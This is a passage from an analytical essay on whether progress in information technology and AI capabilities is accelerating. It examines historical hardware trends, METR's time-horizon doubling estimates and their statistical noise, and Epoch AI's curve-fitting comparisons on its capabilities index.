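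Others used the roadmap as a plain forecast. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains a chart of clock speeds up to 2016. Its source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, shows that every value from 2001 onwards came from the 2002 update of the roadmap. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), Rieber and a co-author pointed out that the chart was wrong, but that transistor counts and computations per dollar had kept growing exponentially. Manufacturers had moved to putting several processor cores on each chip. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) charts thousands of benchmark results from 2017 to 2024, which were still rising.

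### A century of accelerating information technology

Series that cover many technologies at once provide the opposite evidence. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, charted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators brought a thousandfold improvement by 1940, or a doubling every four years. Electronic computers brought a millionfold improvement from 1940 to 1980, or a doubling every two years. Moravec put the latest rate at a thousandfold per decade, or a doubling every year.

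Béla Nagy and three co-authors tested such acceleration formally in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They used six series that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had compiled: the amount of storage, bandwidth and computation that the best technology offered, and the amount that it offered per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The fitted formula was

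y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

Growth is subexponential if the parameter λ is above zero, exponential in the limit as λ approaches zero, and hyperbolic if λ is below zero. This is the hyperbolic rule from the first section with e equal to −λ. When λ is negative, the doubling time falls by the same amount every year, so it eventually reaches zero.

In all six series, λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount, and Nagy and his co-authors rejected the exponential curve. Two exponentials with one break between them scored slightly better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and a double exponential scored nearly as well, but the differences were too small to show which accelerating curve was right. They also found the singularity dates too uncertain to be useful.

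Their explanation for the hyperbola assumes that an innovation arrives when the last of its many requirements is ready. Growth is then subexponential, exponential or hyperbolic, depending on how the arrival times vary. In the hyperbolic case, the arrival times have a latest possible date, which is the singularity. The model can therefore describe acceleration, but it gives no independent reason to expect it.

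The performance trend across a series of technologies can accelerate even though each technology eventually slows down, because new ones replace those that are slowing. The investor Steve Jurvetson describes any single technology as following a stretched S-curve in *Transcending Moore's Law* (steve.blog, 2009). Suppose three successive technologies each improve performance a hundredfold before stalling, over 40, 20 and 10 years. Their average doubling times are then about 6, 3 and 1.5 years. The combined curve accelerates because each technology is replaced sooner than the one before it. If the fourth technology arrives 20 years late, the combined curve stays flat until then.

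Researchers build these series in a way that hides the slowdowns. Nagy and his co-authors kept only record-setting data points, so a mature technology drops out as soon as a better one overtakes it, as vacuum tubes do once transistors are faster. This is a sensible way to track what people could do at each date, but it gives little indication of how soon the next replacement will come.

Koh and Magee's data also ended at a favourable time. They published their database in 2006, so it misses the slowdown in disks after 2010 and covers hardly any of the years after processor clock speeds stopped rising. Storage does not seem to have kept accelerating since. Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn reported in 2017, in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, that disk density had grown by only 14% a year over eight years. Flash memory, which stores data on chips and has replaced disks in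 many uses, was growing at a steady 33% a year. That is still exponential growth, but it is slower than disks at their peak.

### One-off gains and lasting changes of rate

A one-off gain can take years to have its full effect, and during those years it looks like a new rate of progress. If the cost of DNA sequencing had kept falling by 42% a year, it would have dropped from $3 million to about $700,000 by September 2010. The actual cost was under $40,000, so the change of machines cut it at least 17-fold beyond the trend. After that, the cost fell at roughly its old pace for some years and then more slowly. A forecaster who had assumed a single drop from the new machines, followed by a return to the old rate, would have projected about $1,600 for 2016, very close to the actual figure.

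The same caution would have led to a large error for hard disks. At 25% a year from 1971, density would have reached about 68 million bits per square inch in 1991. A forecaster who then dismissed magnetoresistive heads as a one-off gain and kept the 25% rate would have projected about 1 billion bits per square inch for 2003, about one-seventieth of the actual density. The faster rate lasted more than a decade because engineers could keep shrinking the new heads and because two more inventions followed.

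The growth rate alone could not distinguish these cases at the time. Knowing the causes helped more, especially for processors, where engineers could count how many steps were left to remove. It also helped for disks, where the estimate of a limit near 1 trillion bits was about right. But such estimates hold only until a new technology arrives. Perpendicular recording overcame the earlier limit for longitudinal recording, and Grochowski and Halem noted in 2003 that engineers had beaten every past limit on disk density. They also wrote in that paper that growth of 100% a year "must surely slow", which it later did.

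Forecasters can also mistake a lasting slowdown for a temporary shock. Floods in Thailand destroyed hard-drive factories in October 2011, and prices rose. In 2014, Rieber attributed the slower fall in storage prices to the floods, at least for the time being. The floods can explain the jump in prices, but not why density barely grew over the following nine years.

Reasoning models pose a similar problem for AI forecasts, because their steeper slope on Epoch AI's index does not show what caused it. The slope may last as long as the disk trend did if it comes from a method that researchers can keep improving, but it should fade sooner if it comes mostly from a limited source of gains, such as the room for shorter pipeline steps in processors.

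People remember these three cases because they are among the most dramatic. In a broader test, plain extrapolation did reasonably well. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared simple forecasting rules on cost data for many technologies. Assuming a constant yearly rate of improvement worked about as well as assuming that costs fall with cumulative production. Doubling the forecasting horizon roughly quadrupled the typical error, measured on a logarithmic scale.

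## METR's time horizons: reading a doubling time from a few noisy points

Engineers can measure bits per square inch or processor steps per second directly, but METR has to estimate an AI system's time horizon from its successes and failures. It then estimates a doubling time from the horizons of perhaps a dozen leading models. Errors at both stages have little effect on the long-run doubling time, but they make it hard to tell whether it is changing.

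### From task times to a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used 170 of them, with lengths from one second to 30 hours. For example, picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years of experience attempted most of the tasks while METR timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. METR had no usable times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

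Each AI system then attempts every task about eight times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance that a system succeeds on a task that takes people time t, and h and β are fitted separately for each system. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

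In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With a ratio of five, a system with a one-hour 50% horizon would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and about 5% of 30-hour tasks.

METR could reasonably have handled several of these steps differently. It leaves failed human attempts out of the task lengths because people often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Counting a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than six hours would raise the lengths, and using ordinary averages would raise them by about 25%. Choices like these move all the horizons together, so they affect the claim that a model has a two-hour horizon much more than they affect the doubling time.

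### The published doubling times

In the second stage, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 (February 2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. METR got the interval by redrawing the tasks and attempts at random 10,000 times and refitting the line each time.

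This slope is more certain than the horizon of any single model because the models' horizon estimates share many of their errors. If the two-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model that can handle them gets too long a horizon, which raises the line more than it changes its slope.

The same paper contained signs of a faster pace. The newest model, o3, was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and the time horizon doubled every 143 days among 2024 models alone. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* described the trend as doubling every seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024".

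In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The table shows the main doubling-time estimates, in days.

| Task set | Models released | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as of the 2025 paper | 2019 to April 2025 | 207 | 166–240 |
| Original, with later models | since 2019 | 196 | 162–223 |
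| Original, with later models | since 2023 | 165 | 129–211 |
| Original, with later models | since 2024 | 109 | not given |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 | 107–161 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 | not given |

METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023 and combined them with its new estimates for later models. With the combined estimates, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

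Doubling times are shorter in the new set partly because the tasks changed. With largely the same models, the change in tasks cut the estimate since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The measured horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that the new set is better overall. Still, a fifth of the measured pace depended on which tasks happened to pass METR's quality checks in time.

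*METR Time Horizons* put growth after the revision at about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024. Growth of 10x a year means doubling every 110 days, which falls between the two new estimates. Those estimates look further apart in yearly terms, because doubling every 131 days multiplies the horizon by 7 in a year and doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. The analysis forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on compute.

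Estimates "since 2024" also depend on the starting date. On the new task set, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, only half a doubling in 14 months. It then rose to 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 2.6 months. From then until Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it doubled every 3.7 months.

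These calculations are rough because they rely on single models with wide error bars. But they look more like a burst around the arrival of reasoning models, followed by growth that was still fast, than like doubling times that kept shrinking. A trend line fitted from early 2024 starts just before the burst, so its slope includes the jump in level as well as any lasting change in the growth rate.

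### How large a change would have to be to show up

Suppose that a company releases eight models, evenly spread over 24 months, and that their time horizons scatter around the true trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. That is a reasonable amount of scatter for METR's data, because METR describes its error bars as historically about a factor of two in each direction. A 95% interval of one doubling either way corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. Some of that error is common to all models and so doesn't add scatter, but models also depart from the trend for real reasons, which does.

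The standard error of a fitted slope is

σ / √(Σ(t − t̄)²),

where σ is the scatter, t is each model's release date and t̄ is the average date. For the eight models this gives 0.0225 doublings a month. If the true doubling time is five months, the slope is 0.2 doublings a month, and 95% of fits will give a doubling time between 4.1 and 6.4 months. A forecaster could do a lot with that estimate.

Suppose that the doubling time was seven months in the first half and four months in the second. Each half has four models and covers less than half the time, so the standard error of its slope is 0.065, almost three times as large as for the full set. The slopes, 1/7 and 1/4, differ by 0.107 doublings a month, which is about 1.2 times the standard error of their difference, 0.092. If the doubling time had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time.

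The intervals for the separate halves are also wide, with doubling times from 3.7 months to more than five years for the first half and from 2.6 to 8.2 months for the second. Requiring the two lines to meet in the middle leaves the standard error of the change in slope unchanged.

The change would reach two standard errors with about 28 models in the same 24 months, or with twelve models released at the original rate, which would take a little over three years. METR's record since 2019 is longer than this, so the evidence that growth became faster at some point after 2023 is fairly good. The doubling-time interval for models since 2023 on the new tasks (107–161 days) lies just below the interval for the whole original series (162–223 days). But deciding whether the pace changed once or is still changing takes at least three periods with well-measured slopes, and there aren't enough models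 for that.

Fitting fewer parameters does not solve the problem either. In the example, a gradual acceleration that changes the average slope between the two halves by the same amount is also about 1.2 standard errors from a straight line.

### Horizons near the end of the task set

The scatter gets worse for the newest models, which matter most for deciding whether growth is accelerating. METR lists 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 as taking people eight hours or more. People had completed only five of those under timed conditions, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. Earlier horizon estimates had the same shortage of tasks at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original set, although the leading models of 2025 had horizons in that range.

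METR's longest tasks constrain its estimates of time horizons only loosely. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artefact.

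By METR's published figures, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, so its fitted logistic curve was very shallow. At 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks, the curve still gives a success rate of about 37%. For a model with a one-hour horizon, the task set includes plenty of tasks that it almost always fails, and these determine the curve at long task lengths. There were few such tasks for Opus 4.6, so the data hardly constrain that part of its curve.

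In March, METR (2026) examined how far other choices would move the estimate. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had penalised steep curves and so made them too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. A 20% cut to the latest models alone would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by roughly four days. The other choices could have larger effects.

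The right-hand column of this table gives the calculated doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, eleven and a half months apart, assuming Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of exactly one hour.

| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time over the last year |
|---|---|---|
| Published, after the correction | 11 h 59 min | 3.2 months |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h | 3.6 months |
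| Same steepness β for all models | about 8 h 20 min | 3.7 months |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 3.9 months |
| Tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min | 4.0 months |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min | 4.7 months |

In the second row, a better record counterintuitively produces a shorter horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower and move its 50% point to longer tasks.

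METR's analyst worried most about errors in task lengths. About 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks rank among the longest partly because their lengths are overestimated. To gauge the effect, the analyst added more random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. Correcting for the error could lower the horizon by anywhere from nothing to 60%.

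The row for private tasks depends on even fewer data. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the set, shortened the leading model's horizon by 40%, mainly because of four tasks in machine learning research. Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on these four, which account for almost all of its advantage on the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is just good at this kind of optimisation work.

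All the estimates in the table lie within the published interval and imply a doubling time shorter than seven months. They can't show whether doublings got shorter during 2025, because the doubling times they imply range from 3.2 to 4.7 months, a spread as large as most of the changes forecasters argue about. The ends of METR's interval would give 4.9 and 1.9 months. By contrast, halving the horizon of Opus 4.6 would change the average doubling time between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6 only from 5.8 to 6.3 months.

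In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about horizons above 16 hours. METR had also skipped some notable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models most useful for detecting a recent acceleration were the hardest to measure, so the chart did little to show whether one had occurred.

### Whether every doubling is the same size

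An exponential fit to horizons treats the step from 4 minutes to 8 as equal to the step from 4 hours to 8. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested a version of this assumption by reanalysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Its model estimates how hard each task is for AI and lets difficulty rise in any way with the time humans need, instead of requiring a straight line against the logarithm of that time.

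Task difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes and rose in close to a straight line at other lengths. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do 30-minute tasks, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one, although both are tenfold increases in length. Their estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's approach did. They say they do not dispute the exponential growth, which comes from plotting the horizons against release dates.

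The 2024 rise in time horizon from 5 to 60 minutes passed through most of the flat region, so part of its speed probably came from the scale and not from faster progress in ability. The 3.7-month doublings of 2025 took place where difficulty rises steadily, so each one represents more progress than a doubling in the flat region. Measured by difficulty, growth would look less like a sudden jump in 2024 and somewhat more like a build-up into 2025. That could support a gradual acceleration, although the intervals for the 2025 models are wide.

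### An S-curve with its turning point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same record. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models up to November 2025 and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. They aimed to show that the data allow a plateau as well as continued exponential growth, not to make a forecast.

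The result depends on the measure of fit. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for a two-second and a two-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so a 10% error at 170 minutes adds far more to the total than a tenfold error on GPT-2. We can therefore learn very little from their fit about the years before 2024, when horizons were only a few minutes long.

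Their S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes on the original task set. A curve that passes within 5 minutes of such uncertain estimates is fitting the errors in those estimates, so its close fit is weak evidence about the future.

Later models provide a sharper test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR originally estimated 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, so a curve with its inflection point in June must have been near two hours then, which puts its ceiling at about four hours. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is five hours, which is above that ceiling. METR published the Opus 4.6 estimate within two weeks of the date on the preprint.

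Ge and colleagues' other model is more interesting and harder to reject. It multiplies the ability of the basic language model by the ability gained from reasoning, which was added from late 2024, and gives each its own S-curve. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the basic model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, METR's steady exponential came from one technology taking over as another slowed down, much as successive magnetic heads kept hard disks improving, and the exponential will end if no new technology arrives.

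The model allows a period of acceleration only because it includes reasoning as an extra multiplier. In a simplified version, Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced turning points grows exponentially at first and then flattens. On a logarithmic chart, this product always bends downwards, so its doubling times can only lengthen. A forecaster who accepts the model still has to judge when the next technology will arrive, because the fitted curves contain no information about that.

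### Readings that find acceleration

According to METR's tracker page, an exponential fits the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But other analysts have found acceleration, either by analyzing a different quantity or by testing for a bend in the trend.

One analysis replaced the fixed 50% success rate with the human success rate. The human-relative horizon is the task length up to which an AI system succeeds more often than the people who attempted the same tasks. Its author found that this horizon doubled about every 1.9 months and fitted a hyperbola. The definition has some appeal because people also fail at long tasks. It would also give an infinite horizon to a system that beat people at every length, and some forecasters expect AGI to have an infinite horizon.

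But the measure speeds up for a geometric reason. Suppose that the human success rate also follows a logistic curve, with a steepness β_H that is smaller than the AI's β. If the AI's 50% horizon doubles and both steepnesses stay the same, the point where the curves cross moves by

β / (β − β_H) doublings.

If the human curve is half as steep as the AI's, the human-relative horizon doubles twice for every doubling of METR's horizon. If it is about 73% as steep, a seven-month doubling time becomes 1.9 months. As the AI's curve flattens toward the steepness of the human curve, the point where they cross, which is the human-relative horizon, goes to infinity. This can happen even while the ordinary horizon grows at a constant rate.

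The human curve is also poorly measured. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks longer than about a minute. If METR is right that many of these failures had little to do with difficulty, counting them in the human baseline makes the AI look better than it is. The 1.9-month figure measures how quickly AI is overtaking a particular group of contractors on these tasks, so it is a poor basis for extrapolating how long a task AI will be able to do.

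A more direct approach, which its proponents call a test for "jolting", checks whether the slope of the curve is rising (a positive second derivative). A curve of the horizon in minutes has a rising slope even when growth is only exponential, so the test has to use the logarithm of the horizon, which bends upwards only if growth is superexponential.

Estimating acceleration means estimating a second derivative, which magnifies noise. With the eight models of the earlier example, 3.4 months apart, the simplest estimate compares the gain from one model to the next with the gain after that. The scatter in this comparison is about 1.2 doublings, while the acceleration from 7-month to 4-month doublings adds only about 0.09 doublings per step. Fitting a smooth curve through all eight points greatly reduces the noise, but the bend is still only about 1.2 standard errors, as before. A positive estimate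 of acceleration from a record this short would therefore be unsurprising even if the doubling time had never changed.

Hilton gives a superexponential fit a weight of at most about 5%. The data can move such estimates only so far, because a bend of 1.2 standard errors makes the data at most about twice as likely under the best accelerating curve as under the best straight line. A forecaster who gave acceleration 5% beforehand could go up to about 9%, and one who gave it 40% could go up to about 57%. Most of their disagreement would remain, because it came from their views about what drives AI progress.

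A low weight is easiest to defend for a strongly curved hyperbola, which METR's comparison disfavoured in early 2025, but a mild acceleration is much harder to exclude. If the doubling time was eight months in February 2019 and each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the horizon would have risen from GPT-2's two seconds to about 12 hours by February 2026, and the latest doubling would have taken four months. This roughly matches METR's measurements at both ends, although no smooth curve fits the near standstill of 2023 and the rapid growth after it well. Under this formula the horizon becomes infinite in 2032, whereas a single switch to a steady four-month doubling time would match the same two ends without ever becoming infinite.

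### Longer tasks and real work in late 2026

METR addressed the shortage of long tasks in an update of 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

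The article says the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but METR's 2025 paper gave seven. Four months is much closer to the estimate in the January revision, and had apparently become the familiar figure.

The open-ended tasks revealed weaknesses that automatic scoring can hide. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, but the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. A doubling time measured on checkable tasks may therefore hold for some time without being good evidence of how well models can choose a research direction.

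METR had already found large differences between kinds of work. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. Worse performance on a kind of task does not necessarily mean slower improvement. In the 2025 paper, models did worse on "messy" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, but improved on them at a similar rate.

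The more serious challenge is whether time horizons grow as fast on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that horizons in the company data are much shorter and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate, he writes, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply.

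If the gap persists, it will be strong evidence against using METR's doubling times to predict when whole jobs will be automated. But at the recent pace, four months should contain only about one doubling, so a change in which tasks staff hand to AI could hide or exaggerate the growth. Staff may also give better models harder work, which would hold down the success rate.

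## Epoch's capability index: testing eight curves on the same data

METR's chart is hard to read at the top because one set of tasks can only measure models up to a certain ability. Most benchmarks have the same problem, and Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can rely on harder benchmarks as older ones stop being informative. Epoch's researchers have used the ECI and three other measures to test whether straight lines or upward-bending curves better predict AI progress.

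### One scale for many benchmarks

The index uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The researchers estimate every C, D and α together from the whole table of scores. They use no release dates or training budgets, so the method does not assume that newer models are better.

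A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of models it can compare. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore good at ranking models near 145 but nearly useless for ranking models far from it.

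Models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. In Epoch AI's published data for three maths benchmarks, Llama 2-70B has only one score, 70% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a contest for strong high-school students. GPT-5 got 91% on the mock AIME and 27% on the much harder FrontierMath. Combined with many other results, these scores put the three models at about 117, 126 and 150. Scores as extreme as GPT-4's carry little information, so the index now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

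The researchers fix the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This follows from the formula, in which 10 points always multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor (2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI). A different formula could stretch the upper part of the scale and turn a straight trend into a curve, so any acceleration on the ECI is relative to this formula.

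METR's time horizons provide a rough check because they are measured in hours of human work, a unit that has meaning outside the model. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, which is within the range of METR's recent estimates.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI first measured the speed-up with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. The researchers fitted two straight lines that had to meet, tried 5,000 dates for the meeting point and kept the one with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a speed-up of 85%, which they round to 90%. They also found a smaller speed-up of 40% in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

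The evidence for the break was fairly good but not overwhelming. When the researchers resampled the 17 records at random, two lines scored better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. They compared the two lines only with a single line and left testing a smooth exponential for later. Any upward-bending curve might also have scored better than a single line, so this test could not distinguish a trend break from continuing acceleration.

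The 90% range for the date of the break ended on 19 August 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September. If reasoning models caused the speed-up, the break should not come before them, but a jump in level could explain the early date. Epoch AI's later analysis fits a separate line to reasoning models. That line starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when the line for other models is at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points is about nine months of progress at the old rate. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. Requiring the lines to meet therefore makes a jump in level look like an earlier change in slope.

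Models without reasoning had also sped up, though. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, the longest lead of any model, according to Epoch AI. The record rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus's in February 2024. Over the next year, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The published rate of 6 points a year for these models is an average of an almost flat year and a fast one.

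GPT-4 may have been so far ahead of other models that they took a year to catch up. If not, part of the speed-up came from something other than reasoning, which makes a gradual acceleration more plausible.

### Eight curves and a test on later data

The April 2026 report by Epoch AI compared more kinds of curve. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a maths index that the researchers built from several benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML. In the formulas below, y is the score (or the logarithm of the horizon) and t is the number of years since the first observation.

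| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning models and the rest | jumps, then constant at a new rate |
| Bent line | a line with at most one bend | changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c × ln t) | rises by less each year |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
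| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 − t) | becomes infinite at t0 |

The last five curves represent continuing acceleration, and the reasoning split and the bent line allow a trend break. None of the eight levels off towards a ceiling, unlike the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data. If a straight line fits best in this test, that would therefore be little evidence about whether a plateau is coming.

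Curves with more parameters usually fit past data more closely, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. For the ECI, they fitted all eight curves to the data up to June 2024, predicted the later scores and recorded the errors. They then added one more observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until they ran out of data, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. They looked at errors over several periods but decided in advance to rank the curves by the typical error within six months.

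They repeated the exercise with four versions of each dataset, because a burst of releases can look like faster progress. One version contained only record-setting models, and another only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day, one by holding the last record until the next and the other by drawing a line between records. The broad conclusions were the same.

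Finally, the researchers used a leave-one-out check to test how much the ranking depended on individual models. They removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the series for daily data, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. This threshold is easy to meet with 20 or fewer observations, because one removal that reverses the order is enough. The researchers present the check as an approximation, not a formal statistical test.

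### Why the trend break came out ahead

The reasoning split did best on the ECI, METR's horizons and the maths index, with several accelerating curves close behind.

The three measures overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For instance, both the maths index and the ECI include FrontierMath and the mock AIME. All three also lean towards programming and maths, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

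WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. The researchers suggest that its rules, which allow five code submissions and no outside tools, are unlike the conditions recent training has focused on. They also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so they could easily have missed a break.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts results on the WeirdML benchmark into time horizons and finds a doubling about every five months from June 2023 to February 2026. The horizon rose from 24 minutes to 1.9 hours in the year to June 2024, a doubling every 5.3 months. It then jumped to 6.2 hours with o1-preview in September and doubled about every six and a half months after that. The early estimates are very uncertain, but the pattern resembles that of DNA sequencing, where new machines brought a large one-off gain and progress then returned to roughly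 its old rate.

The reasoning split also had an advantage in the test that no forecaster has in practice. In June 2024, a forecaster could have drawn a straight line or a hyperbola through the ECI, but not a separate line for reasoning models, because no company had released such a model yet. The split's good result is evidence that progress has been fairly steady within each group of models, but not that forecasters could have predicted the break or could predict the next one.

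If progress is still accelerating, the trend for reasoning models should bend upwards. A rough check is to fit a quadratic to the 13 record scores that Epoch AI lists for reasoning models up to June 2026. The fitted pace of improvement rises by 2.6 points per year each year, with a standard error of 2.5. If the true pace were constant, chance would produce a bend at least this large about a third of the time.

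A bend of that size would add only about 0.3 points to a six-month forecast, while the records scatter around the straight line by about 1.2 points. Over three years it would add about 12 points, or ten months of progress at the current rate. Epoch's test therefore works well for rejecting a single line, which missed a large jump, but poorly for choosing between a trend break and a mild acceleration.

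### Whether a second acceleration began in 2026

In spring 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether progress had sped up again. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. Outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 on the ECI, close to the trend, while Anthropic's internal version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months.

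Todd thought that Mythos was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute. Such an increase brings future gains forward, so if Anthropic couldn't repeat it, progress should slow afterwards. He doubted that AI-assisted research was the cause, because he estimated that it sped up overall AI progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

Todd also considered whether models were learning general skills of planning and correcting errors, in which case a model that can manage a task of several weeks might soon manage one of several months. A reader objected that junior programmers who are good at projects lasting weeks don't automatically become good at planning projects lasting years. The objection seems right about how quickly the skills carry over, but it doesn't show that they never do.

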